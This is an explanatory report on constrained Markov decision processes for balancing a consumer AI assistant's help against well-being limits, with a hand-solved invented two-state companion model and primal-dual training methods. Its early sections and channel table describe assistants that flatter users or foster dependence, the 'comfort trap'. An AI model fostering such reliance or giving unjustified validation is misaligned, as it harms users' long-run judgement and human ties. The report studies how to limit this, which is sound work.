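# Constrained Markov decision processes for balancing several well-being goals in a consumer AI assistant

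## What a constrained Markov decision process is

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices to maximize one total score while keeping certain other totals within set limits. Eitan Altman set out the standard theory in 1999. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe it as the prevailing formalism for safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error while respecting safety requirements. Many of their examples are physical, such as a robot arm with a torque limit or a power grid that must hold its voltage.

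An AI assistant for the general public has a similar problem, because it can please a user today and leave that user more reliant on it next month. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a kind reply and perhaps a true one, but repeating it over several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Scoring each reply separately would not detect this effect. *Beyond Feeling Better* (Wang, Young and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "comfort trap" for the general pattern, in which help in the moment weakens the user's own capacities over time. A CMDP would let a designer maximise the help while limiting the loss of those capacities. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published account of a consumer assistant trained on well-being limits in this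 way, so what follows combines established theory with proposals and invented examples.

### A conversation as a decision process

Without the limits, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the parts with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the transition is how the room then warms or cools. The reward is one point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target. The policy is the rule for choosing on or off at each temperature.

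A conversation has the same parts. Suppose a user has quarrelled with her sister and has come to the assistant four evenings in a row. The state consists of those facts and the text of the chat so far. The action is the assistant's next reply, which might comfort her or ask whether she has spoken to her sister. The transition covers what happens afterwards, including offline. With invented numbers, the probability that she comes back tomorrow without having phoned her sister might be 0.7 after the comforting reply and 0.4 after the question. The reward might be her rating of how supported she felt. A policy is the rule, possibly randomised, that the assistant uses to pick a reply in each state.

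In symbols, an MDP is a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything in the past that still matters has to be part of the state. The policy's long-run return is the expected total reward,

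$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\, r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2, a_2) + \cdots \big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later.

The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much effects a month away count. If a user exchanges ten turns a day with the assistant, an effect thirty days away has about 5% of the weight of an immediate effect when $\gamma = 0.99$ per turn, and about 74% when $\gamma = 0.999$. A designer who cares about slow harms needs the larger value, or a model whose steps are whole sessions instead of turns.

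Transitions also make training harder. *MICA* (2026), which presents a method for training emotional-support systems, notes that earlier replies alter the user's later emotional state. Two simulated conversations with the same opening therefore usually diverge after the first turn, and a trainer can no longer compare replies given in matching situations. A score for the whole conversation can show that it ended well, but not which replies helped.

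Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train on human preference scores, avoids the difficulty by leaving transitions out. Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first tune a raw text-predicting model on examples of good answers, so that it responds to questions instead of continuing the text. People then compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any answer a single score. In the last step, the assistant answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. Each prompt comes from a dataset and each answer ends its episode, so the answer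 doesn't affect the next prompt. If raters like two replies equally, RLHF cannot favor the one that leaves the user less reliant a month later. Lambert notes that developers can model multi-turn conversation as a longer problem, and a CMDP for well-being would need to do so.

### Adding the limits

A CMDP keeps everything in the MDP and adds further scores. Call each separately measured score of the assistant's behaviour, or of its effect on the user, a channel. One channel supplies the reward. Each of the others has a cost function $C_k(s,a)$ and a limit $d_k$, the number that its long-run total may not cross. The full problem is

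$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K,$$

where $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is the same discounted expected sum as before with $C_k$ in place of $r$. The units deserve attention. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a steady cost of 0.2 per turn adds up to 20, so a designer who wants "0.2 per turn on average" has to write $d_k = 20$ or multiply the sum by $1-\gamma$.

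Some goals set a lower limit instead of an upper one, such as keeping contact with friends at or above some level $b$. If $G$ measures contact, then $J_G(\pi) \ge b$ is equivalent to $J_{-G}(\pi) \le -b$, which is an upper limit like the other constraints.

Wang and colleagues propose a programme of this kind for emotional dialogue, though they have not built it. It maximises a weighted sum of four scores, which cover a single reply, a conversation, the long run and the end of the user's relationship with the system. It also has three constraints. Dependence, measured as the share of a user's episodes of managing emotion in which she turns to the system, must not exceed $\delta$. Autonomy must reach $\alpha_0$; a value-laden decision counts as autonomous only if the user freely took up the guidance, steered it by her own goals and then judged the result. Social connectedness, measured as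 the change between the first session and the last, must not fall below $\sigma_0$. That change is the sum of the changes from session to session, so it can be written as a running total, as a CMDP requires. They add that the programme can be implemented only once someone has the measurements.

A set of limits is feasible if at least one policy can meet all of them. The theory assumes feasibility, but a designer who sets each limit separately can easily choose an infeasible set. For example, there may be policies that meet either a low ceiling on dependence or a high floor on felt support, but none that meets both. The best policy may also have to choose randomly between replies to meet a limit exactly.

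### Well-being and the channels that stand in for it

None of the scores so far measures well-being itself. Anderson and colleagues define well-being broadly, as the extent to which an interaction supports a person's longer-run functioning and life outcomes, beyond any lift in mood. Mood and well-being can differ: an athlete in a hard training session feels bad but is doing well, and a smoker who enjoys a cigarette may regret the habit. This report uses that broad definition as its working one and treats momentary feeling as one channel among several. Researchers measure longer-run well-being with questionnaires such as the PERMA Profiler, which covers several dimensions of flourishing, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale, on which people judge their lives as a whole. Anderson and colleagues recommend both for studies of groups, with opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation,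 but neither questionnaire produces a score for each reply.

The assistant never sees the state it is supposed to look after. Wang and colleagues split the user's hidden state into passing emotion and four slower capacities: regulating emotion, coping, deciding for oneself and staying connected to others. Observers get only noisy proxies, $m_k = M(s_k) + \eta_k$, where $M$ stands for the questionnaires and behavioural markers and $\eta_k$ for the error. The usual remedy is to have the policy act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state given everything observed so far. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) builds such a tracker for personalised dialogue and reports gains over strong language-model baselines. It tests the tracker on healthcare dialogues because those datasets include labels for the user's underlying state. Ordinary chat logs have no such labels,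 so a limit on dependence there applies only to an estimate. If the estimate is 0.05 too low, true dependence can exceed the limit by 0.05 without the logs showing a violation.

The table lists six plausible channels for a general assistant. The measures for dependence and for contact with other people are adapted from those of Wang and colleagues. The pattern of relying on the assistant for ordinary decisions comes from Anderson and colleagues. The other entries are illustrations.

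| Channel | What it scores | What an operator could log |
|---|---|---|
| Task help | Whether the user got done what she came to do | Finished tasks, repeated requests for the same thing, a rating afterwards |
| Felt support | How understood and relieved the user feels now | A one-question rating before and after a session |
| Dependence | Reliance that displaces the user's own judgement or other people | Share of upsetting episodes brought to the assistant; requests to settle ordinary decisions |
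| Sycophancy | Agreement or validation that the evidence does not justify | Graded replies to test prompts built on a weak premise |
| Contact with other people | Whether the user's human ties hold up | A periodic connectedness questionnaire; self-reported talks with friends or family |
| Crisis response | Whether the assistant responds adequately to signs of danger | Each flagged message, the reply, and a reviewer's grade |

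The dependence measure can't be calculated from the logs alone. The chat history contains its numerator, the episodes the user brought to the assistant. But the denominator also includes episodes the user handled alone or took to a friend, and the operator learns of those only if the user reports them. Loneliness can also be a cause of dependence as well as an effect. Wang and colleagues cite work by Folk and Dunn in which lower connectedness predicted greater later reliance on AI companionship, so a rise in dependence among lonely users is weak evidence that the assistant caused it.

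Researchers have little practice with these slower channels. Wang and colleagues coded 91 papers on emotional dialogue and related systems. Of the 60 that built or evaluated a system, 57 aimed at relief, and none of the 91 measured changes in users' capacities or followed users over time. The coding used only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed some measures, but the gap is wide enough that it would probably remain if the full papers were read.

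### Four ways to encode a second goal

Limiting a long-run total is one of at least four ways to include dependence or sycophancy in an objective, and papers do not always distinguish between them.

The simplest way to balance several goals is to add up the channels using fixed weights, which are set in advance and do not change during training. For example, the reward might be felt support minus 0.5 times dependence. A style of reply that raises support by 0.3 and dependence by 0.4 then gains 0.1 in reward, however dependent the user already is. Kushwaha and colleagues object that such weights need tuning and do not guarantee that any limit holds. In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025) object that fixed weights ignore context, so one setting can be too cautious for some users and dangerously permissive for others. Methods for solving a CMDP also produce a weight on each channel, but they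 derive it from the limit. This weight, called the multiplier, measures how much reward would be gained per unit by loosening the limit slightly.

The standard CMDP constraint is an average limit, which caps the expected value over many turns or users. *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Halev and Liu, 2021) distinguishes a discounted version, like the one above, from a plain mean over the steps. Suppose the limit is that users bring on average no more than 20% of their upsetting episodes to the assistant. If nine users bring 10% and a tenth brings 100%, the average is 19%, so the limit is met even though the tenth user has stopped turning to anyone else. The paper also describes a probabilistic version, which caps the chance of a large total. For example, a limit that at most 5% of users may bring more than half of their episodes to the assistant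 would be broken in this case.

A per-turn limit must hold for every response: $C_k(s_t, a_t) \le \omega_k$ at each $t$. For example, every reply to a message that discloses suicidal intent should offer a route to human help, regardless of how well the assistant does on other replies. Engineers often enforce such limits outside the learned policy, with a filter that checks each proposed action and replaces a forbidden one with the nearest permitted one. This works when the filter can evaluate the condition directly, which Liu and colleagues call an explicit constraint. It is fairly easy to check whether a reply offers a route to help, but a requirement that the reply not make matters worse is an implicit constraint. To enforce it, the filter needs a learned prediction of the reply's effect, and that prediction can be wrong.

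The remaining encoding is a strict priority order, or lexicographic order. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) defines it in stages: keep the policies that maximise the first channel, then among those keep the ones that maximise the second, and so on. The paper calls this "qualitatively different" from maximising one reward under a limit on another. The order needs no preset limit $d_k$, which helps when nobody knows what level of safety is attainable. Its drawback is that the second channel does little more than break ties. With safety first, a reply that scores 0.91 for safety and 0.2 for help beats one that scores 0.90 and 0.9, whereas a safety floor of 0.85 would let the second reply win. Skalse and colleagues reduce this problem by allowing a small tolerance at each stage.

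Huang and colleagues applied a priority order to language models, which they called "trustworthy-before-helpful". Their main example is a user who asks what to do about thoughts of self-harm. The reply must above all do no harm, but a generic refusal also fails the person. They had small open models write and grade their own answers, then trained them on pairs in which the preferred answer was safer, or equally safe and more helpful. Their stated goal, however, is for safety to meet a preset threshold before helpfulness counts, which is a limit rather than a strict order. Their results also look better when judged by a limit. On one set of test prompts, with GPT-4o as judge, their version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 8.85 for harmlessness and 6.22 for helpfulness, while ordinary fine-tuning of the same model scored 9.79 and 3.20. Under a strict order with harmlessness first, the ordinary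 fine-tuned model is better, but Huang and colleagues would probably disagree.

Writers use "hard" for more than one of these encodings; Kushwaha and colleagues apply it to both average limits and per-turn limits. An average limit is hard because no amount of extra reward can make up for exceeding it on average, though single turns and single users may go well past it. A per-turn limit is also hard for each response. A strict order is hard in another sense: no gain in a lower-ranked goal can make up for any loss in a higher-ranked one, but the order doesn't guarantee a particular level of any goal. A fixed weight is not hard in any of these senses, since enough extra reward can always offset a higher cost.

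The choice of limit depends partly on the channel. Crisis response can have a per-turn limit because a reviewer can judge a single reply. Dependence builds up over weeks and doesn't show in any single reply, so a designer has to limit it over time, and for each user separately if the limit is to account for the tenth user in the example.

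## An invented companion assistant, solved by hand

A model with two states and two actions is small enough to solve on paper, and it shows how limits, weights and multipliers are related. The numbers below are invented and were chosen to keep the arithmetic short.

The user is either steady or reliant. A reliant user brings the assistant troubles she would once have handled alone or taken to a friend. At each turn the assistant either comforts her or guides her, for example by asking what she has already tried. She likes comfort equally in both states, and she likes guidance less than comfort, especially when she is reliant.

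| User's state | Assistant's action | Satisfaction | Chance that her state changes by the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Comfort | 1.0 | 0.2 (becomes reliant) |
| Steady | Guide | 0.8 | 0.05 (becomes reliant) |
| Reliant | Comfort | 1.0 | 0.1 (recovers) |
| Reliant | Guide | 0.4 | 0.4 (recovers) |

Satisfaction is the reward. The dependence channel has a cost of 1 on each turn when the user is reliant and 0 otherwise, so its long-run average is the share of turns on which she is reliant. For simplicity, the assistant can see which state she is in, though a real assistant could only estimate it. All turns also count equally, so reward and cost are measured as long-run averages without discounting.

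### Four deterministic policies

A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, so there are four possible policies. Under each one, the user becomes reliant as often as they recover in the long run. If the assistant always comforts, 0.2 times the steady share must equal 0.1 times the reliant share, so the user is reliant two-thirds of the time. The same calculation gives the other rows.

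| Action when steady | Action when reliant | Reliant share | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Comfort | 2/3 | 1.0 |
| Comfort | Guide | 1/3 | 0.8 |
| Guide | Comfort | 1/3 | 0.867 |
| Guide | Guide | 1/9 | 0.756 |

An assistant trained on satisfaction alone would learn the first policy, which has the highest rating and the most reliant users. The two middle policies produce the same share of reliant users, but guiding the steady user is better because it lowers satisfaction by only 0.2 each time, compared with 0.6 for guiding a user who is already reliant.

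Suppose the designer limits the reliant share to 0.2. Only one of the four policies, constant guidance, meets this limit, and it lowers the share further than necessary, to 0.11. A policy that sometimes comforts reliant users might stay within the limit and please users more.

### Occupancy and the linear programme

To find the best such policy, it helps to describe a policy by its occupancy, $\mu(s,a)$, which is the long-run share of turns on which the user is in state $s$ and the assistant takes action $a$. Every long-run average is a weighted sum of these shares. Maximising satisfaction under a limit is therefore a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, state the general version, a standard result from Altman's theory. With $S$ and $R$ for steady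 and reliant, and $C$ and $G$ for comfort and guide, the programme here is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{\mu \ge 0}\quad & \mu_{SC} + 0.8\,\mu_{SG} + \mu_{RC} + 0.4\,\mu_{RG} \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \mu_{RC} + \mu_{RG} \le 0.2, \\
& 0.2\,\mu_{SC} + 0.05\,\mu_{SG} = 0.1\,\mu_{RC} + 0.4\,\mu_{RG}, \\
& \mu_{SC} + \mu_{SG} + \mu_{RC} + \mu_{RG} = 1.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint limits dependence, the second balances becoming reliant against recovering, and the third makes the shares add up to one.

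Write $\rho$ for the reliant share, $\mu_{RC}+\mu_{RG}$. Eliminating the two comfort terms leaves

$$\text{satisfaction} = 1 - 0.2\,\mu_{SG} - 0.6\,\mu_{RG}, \qquad \mu_{SG} + 2\,\mu_{RG} = \tfrac{4}{3} - 2\rho.$$

The second equation gives the amount of guidance needed to hold the reliant share at $\rho$. Guiding a reliant user for one turn counts twice as much toward that amount as guiding a steady user, but it lowers satisfaction three times as much. The plan that loses the least satisfaction therefore guides steady users first.

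At $\rho = 0.2$ the right-hand side is 0.933. Steady users account for 80% of turns, so guiding them every time contributes 0.8. The remaining 0.133 must come from reliant users, which requires $\mu_{RG} = 0.067$. Reliant users account for 20% of turns, so the assistant guides them on one third of their turns. Satisfaction is $1 - 0.16 - 0.04 = 0.8$, compared with 0.756 under constant guidance.

The shape of the set of achievable occupancies explains why the best policy involves chance. Altman and Shwartz (1991) showed in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies* that this set is convex and that its corners are the deterministic policies, extending earlier results for finite models. Here the set is a quadrilateral with the four policies at its corners. A linear objective always has a best point at a corner, so an MDP without limits never needs randomisation. The lecture notes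 *Linear Programming Methods* (2009) describe a limit as a cut through this shape, which makes new corners partway along the edges. The optimum here is one of these new corners, on the edge between always guiding and guiding only steady users.

The decision problem for a real assistant is much too large for this calculation, because its state includes the text of the conversation. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) timed a commercial solver on random problems with 5,000 states, ten actions and ten limits. The solver took more than twelve minutes on a laptop for the denser problems. Larger problems need iterative methods, which the next section covers.

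### What "one time in three" could mean for users

An operator could implement the optimal policy in at least three ways. One is to choose the assistant's action at random on each turn with a reliant user. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) points out that random choice is hard to defend in many applications because it raises questions of accountability and explanation. A user might reasonably ask why the assistant comforted her on Monday and questioned her on Tuesday when nothing had changed.

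The assistant could instead guide on every third turn with a reliant user. This produces the same long-run shares without randomness, but the assistant has to keep count. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) proves that such a rotation is optimal when there is a single average limit.

The operator could also draw once per user, permanently assigning 40% of users to the policy that guides only steady users and 60% to constant guidance. The average reliant share would still be 0.2 and average satisfaction 0.8. However, the first group would be reliant in a third of their turns indefinitely, while under the other two schemes each user's share settles at 0.2. A limit on the average across all users permits all three schemes, but a limit for each user would rule out the single draw.

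### The multiplier as a price

If the designer loosens the limit on the reliant share from 0.20 to 0.21, the best attainable satisfaction rises from 0.800 to 0.805, so the multiplier is 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls a multiplier the shadow price of a constrained resource, which in this model is the allowed reliant share.

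The multiplier, which is the satisfaction gained per unit of loosening, depends on the current limit $d$. For $d$ between 1/9 and 1/3, the best satisfaction is $0.7 + 0.5d$, so the multiplier is 0.5. Between 1/3 and 2/3, the best satisfaction is $0.733 + 0.4d$, so the multiplier is 0.4. It is lower because the assistant no longer needs to guide reliant users in this range. Loosening the limit only reduces guidance of steady users, which lowers satisfaction less. Above 2/3, the multiplier is zero because the assistant can always comfort users and still meet the limit.

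Multipliers can be interpreted the same way in systems that use language models. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes an agent that answers questions from a knowledge graph under separate budgets for graph edges, interaction steps and tokens. The multiplier on the token budget is the accuracy the agent would gain per additional token. For a companion assistant, the multiplier would be measured in satisfaction per unit of dependence, which is much harder to interpret because neither quantity has a natural unit.

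A designer can also find the multiplier by trying different values. For each value of $\lambda$, the designer finds the policy that maximises satisfaction minus $\lambda(\rho - 0.2)$. The maximum is 0.813 at $\lambda = 0.4$, 0.800 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.809 at $\lambda = 0.6$. The lowest of these maxima, at $\lambda = 0.5$, equals the constrained optimum. This agreement is not specific to these numbers, since Altman proves in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the corresponding pair of linear programmes has no gap under appropriate conditions.

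### Why the multiplier does not work as a fixed weight

After finding the multiplier, the designer might drop the limit and train the assistant on satisfaction minus 0.5 times the reliant share. The four deterministic policies would then score as follows.

| Action when steady | Action when reliant | Satisfaction minus 0.5 × reliant share |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Comfort | 0.667 |
| Comfort | Guide | 0.633 |
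| Guide | Comfort | 0.700 |
| Guide | Guide | 0.700 |

The last two policies tie, and so does every mixture of them, including the one the designer wants. Training on this reward could therefore settle on a reliant share anywhere from 11% to 33%. No weight makes 20% the unique best result. At a weight of 0.49, the best policy is to guide only steady users, which gives a reliant share of 33%, and at 0.51 it is constant guidance, which gives 11%.

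*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* argues that, in general, a weighted sum cannot single out a solution to a constrained problem whose only solutions are randomised. The weighted sum turns the problem back into an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy has the same expected result against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, but only an equal mix remains safe if the opponent adapts. In a CMDP, the multiplier corresponds to the adapting opponent and would rise if the policy exceeded the limit.

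The post uses the argument against a strong reading of Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, on which a single reward function is enough for any problem. The problem is less serious in practice here, because a designer who would accept a reliant share of 11% could use any weight a little above 0.5 and lose 0.044 in satisfaction. The argument matters more when the deterministic policies on either side of the limit are far apart, or when neither is acceptable.

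### Adding a limit on guidance

The policy above gives guidance on 87% of turns. Many people would find such an assistant tiresome, and satisfaction scores may not reflect this until those people have left. Suppose the designer therefore adds a second limit, allowing guidance on at most 80% of turns, or $\mu_{SG} + \mu_{RG} \le 0.8$.

Both limits now bind, meaning the best policy meets each exactly. The guidance limit gives $\mu_{SG} + \mu_{RG} = 0.8$, and the dependence limit still requires $\mu_{SG} + 2\mu_{RG} = 0.933$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $\mu_{RG} = 0.133$, so $\mu_{SG} = 0.667$. The assistant guides steady users with probability 5/6 and reliant users with probability 2/3, and satisfaction falls to 0.787. Reliant users now receive guidance twice as often as before. With fewer turns of guidance available, the assistant has to use more of them on reliant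 users, because guidance reduces dependence most there, even though these users dislike it more.

When both limits bind, the best satisfaction is

$$0.467 + 0.8\,d_1 + 0.2\,d_2,$$

where $d_1$ is the limit on the reliant share and $d_2$ the limit on guidance. The multipliers are therefore 0.8 and 0.2. The designer has not touched the dependence limit, but its price has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. Before, the assistant could meet a slightly tighter dependence limit by guiding more. Now it has to move guidance from steady users to reliant ones. Lowering the reliant share by 0.01 means moving 2% of all turns in this way, at a cost of 0.4 in satisfaction for each turn moved, or 0.008 in total.

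Each multiplier thus measures how fast the best achievable objective value improves as one limit is loosened and the others stay fixed. If a team tunes the dependence channel and later adds a limit on guidance, the old trade-off may no longer apply. Adding a limit that does not bind leaves the trade-off unchanged. For example, if the designer had allowed guidance on up to 0.9 of turns, the assistant would still guide on 0.867 of them, and the multiplier on the dependence limit would still be 0.5.

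With one limit, the optimal policy randomised in one state; with two, it randomises in both states. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* proves that a finite model with long-run averages and $K$ limits has an optimal policy that randomises in at most $K$ states. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that an optimal mixture of deterministic policies needs at most $r+1$ of them, where $r$ is the number of independent binding limits. Three are enough here. Assigning 60% of users to constant guidance, 20% to guidance only when they are steady and 20% to guidance only when they are reliant meets both limits exactly.

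Using the two multipliers as fixed weights in a reward works even less well than before. The reward is satisfaction minus 0.8 times the reliant share minus 0.2 times the guidance share, which equals 0.467 for all four deterministic policies and every mixture of them. Training on it would therefore not favor any policy over another.

### Limits that no policy can meet

If the designer lowers the guidance limit further, to 0.733, the assistant has to guide reliant users every time and steady users two-thirds of the time, and satisfaction is 0.773. Below 0.733 no policy is feasible, because the assistant can't give enough guidance to hold the reliant share at 0.2. Satisfaction falls by only 0.013 as the guidance limit tightens from 0.8 to 0.733, so a designer watching satisfaction would have little warning that the two constraints are about to conflict.

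A designer who asks for 0.70 can fix the problem by raising the guidance limit to 0.733 or the dependence limit to 0.211. The arithmetic doesn't show which is better, and a later section discusses who should make such choices. When the limits can't all be met, an algorithm by Grontas and colleagues finds the smallest shift in the constraints that would make them feasible, along with a policy for the shifted problem. However, it measures the shift as a distance between occupancies, which does not measure harm to users.

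In the paper's own example, an agent had to cross a grid with 45 obstacles under one limit on collisions and another on path length. When the two limits clashed and the path limit was tight, the resulting compromise policy appeared to choose at random between reaching the goal by a route that was not safe enough and wandering safely without reaching it. A companion assistant built this way could encourage too much dependence in some conversations and give too little support in others, while its averages looked like a reasonable compromise.

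For a small, known model like this one, checking feasibility is another linear programme and takes little time. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes two changes that make the check much harder. If the designer insists on deterministic policies, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves all large cases quickly. Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that it can also become NP-hard when the channels have different discount factors. An assistant's designer might well want different factors, to look months ahead for dependence and only days ahead for satisfaction.

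### Every binding limit implies a weight

Designers sometimes set limits to avoid specifying how much satisfaction a given amount of dependence is worth. In *Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes*, de Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2021) describe this use of constraints, in which each secondary objective gets a minimum level of performance. They recommend limits on averages, since all the objectives then get the same treatment.

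But a binding limit still implies a weight. A designer who limits the reliant share to 0.2 in the first version of the model gives up half a point of satisfaction for each further point of dependence avoided. If that rate seems too high or too low to her, she has reason to change the limit. She can't know the rate until someone solves the problem, because it depends on how users respond as well as on the limit she chooses.

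Limits and weights differ in practice when users' responses change, because a fixed weight holds the exchange rate between goals constant but does not cap reliance. Suppose guidance becomes less protective, so that steady users who receive it become reliant with probability 0.08 instead of 0.05. With the weight fixed at 0.55, the best policy before the change is constant guidance, and the reliant share is 11%. After the change, the best policy is to guide only steady users, and the reliant share rises to 44%.

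If the designer solves the problem again with a limit of 0.2, the reliant share stays where it was. The assistant then guides reliant users 73% of the time instead of 33%, satisfaction falls from 0.8 to 0.752, and the multiplier rises to 0.56. If the operator leaves the old policy running instead, the reliant share rises to 29%, well over the limit, and the operator would discover this only by measuring again how users respond.

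## Solution methods, and a monitoring task that fixed weights cannot solve

The linear programme that solved the two-state companion model has one variable for every pair of state and action. Even if a real assistant's state were only a 20-token message from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), there would be about $10^{94}$ states. The programme also needs every transition probability, and nobody knows how likely each user is to react in a given way to each reply. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Dong and Wang, 2021) gives the same two reasons for preferring methods that learn from simulated or recorded experience.

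### The primal-dual loop

The most widely used of these is the primal-dual method, which searches for the policy and the multiplier together. With a single limit $d$ on a cost, it repeats three steps:

1. Hold the multiplier $\lambda$ fixed and improve the policy on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. This is an ordinary MDP, so any standard learning method will do.
2. Run the new policy and estimate its long-run cost, $J_C$.
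3. Change the multiplier to $\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The loop raises the penalty weight for the next round if the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it if the policy is below the limit. The designer chooses the limit and the step size, and the loop searches for the weight.

Here is the loop on the two-state model, with the reliant share limited to 0.2, a step size of 1 and a starting multiplier of 0. In each round the policy step finds the best policy exactly.

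| Multiplier | Best policy | Reliant share | Satisfaction | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always comfort | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.467 |
| 0.467 | Guide steady users only | 0.333 | 0.867 | 0.600 |
| 0.600 | Always guide | 0.111 | 0.756 | 0.511 |
| 0.511 | Always guide | 0.111 | 0.756 | 0.422 |
| 0.422 | Guide steady users only | 0.333 | 0.867 | 0.556 |
| 0.556 | Always guide | 0.111 | 0.756 | 0.467 |

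The multiplier is back at 0.467, and the last five rows repeat forever. Over these rows, the reliant share and satisfaction average exactly 0.2 and 0.8, their values at the constrained optimum. But the policy step returns only deterministic policies, so it never returns the optimal policy, which guides reliant users on one third of their turns.

A smaller step size doesn't stop the policy from switching. With $\eta = 0.1$, the multiplier ends up within 0.014 of its correct value of 0.5, but the policy still switches between reliant shares of 33% and 11%, again with two rounds at 33% for every three at 11%.

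Solving the policy step exactly would take a great deal of computation for a large model. Chen and colleagues prove that a single cautious improvement per round is enough. Their update shifts probability towards the better actions without jumping to the best one, and after $T$ rounds the error is of order $\log(T)/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes somewhat more than four times as many rounds. They also study problems whose many parts are linked only by a shared limit. For a given multiplier, a solver can treat each part separately, so the work grows in proportion to the number of parts instead of exponentially. A limit on average dependence across all users has this structure, so once the multiplier is fixed, a solver can find the best treatment of each user without considering the others.

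### Which policy to release

Since the loop never settles, the operator has to choose which policy to give users. If training on the two-state model stops at a random point in the cycle, there is a 40% chance that the last policy leaves users reliant in a third of their turns, well over the limit. Otherwise the last policy is constant guidance, which meets the limit but gives up more satisfaction than necessary.

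Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that practitioners normally use the last policy, while the usual proofs cover a mixture of all the policies that training produced. To use the mixture, an operator stores every policy and draws one at random. Chen and colleagues define the mixture so that the draw happens once, at the start, and the chosen policy then runs indefinitely. In the two-state model, this is the previous section's once-per-user draw, which leaves 40% of users permanently under the more permissive policy. Lu and colleagues object to storing every policy. They also object to the guarantee, because the limit holds only on average over the draw and any single policy in the mixture may violate it badly.

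Merging the stored policies into one is difficult. Averaging their action probabilities over the cycle would have the assistant guide reliant users on 60% of their turns. The reliant share would then be 15% and satisfaction 0.776, which is not the optimum. Constant guidance produces fewer reliant turns, so it should get less weight on those turns. Weighting each policy by how often its users are reliant gives the correct rate of one third, but for a real assistant nobody can list those frequencies state by state. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) also point out in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that averaging policies is different from averaging the parameters that encode them, and they know of no practical way to represent the averaged policy without storing the whole sequence.

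### The monitoring task

In the two-state model, a designer could avoid most of this trouble by using a fixed weight slightly above 0.5 and accepting constant guidance. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe a monitoring task that fixed weights cannot solve. An agent moves between a base, $R_0$, and two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

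The agent can solve this by choosing between its two options with equal probability in every place. It then spends a third of its time in each place, which meets both limits exactly.

Suppose a designer tries to produce this behaviour with a weighted reward that gives one point for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for each step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step in $R_2$.

- If both weights are below 1, the base is the most valuable place. The agent can't stay there, so it returns at every second step and spends half its time there. The other half can't supply two separate thirds.
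- If $\lambda_1$ is above 1 and larger than $\lambda_2$, the agent settles in $R_1$ for good and never visits $R_2$. The same happens the other way round.
- If both weights equal 1, every place is worth the same and every policy is optimal, including the right one and all the wrong ones.

The correct multipliers are 1 and 1, but they carry no information about what the agent should do. Any other weights make the agent break a limit. The two-state model had one deterministic policy that met its limit, but here every deterministic policy breaks a limit, so adjusting the weights can't produce even a cautious approximation.

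An ordinary primal-dual loop has the same trouble, since it solves a weighted problem in every round. It alternates between policies that each break a limit, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues stress that stopping at some round does not guarantee a nearly optimal policy. They therefore make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent sees many combinations of location and multipliers, which don't yet follow the update rule, and learns the best action for each combination. After release, the multipliers start at zero, and every few steps the agent raises the multiplier of any region it has neglected and lowers that of any region it has visited more than required. Each multiplier thus records the shortfall in visits to its region, and a large enough shortfall sends the agent there.

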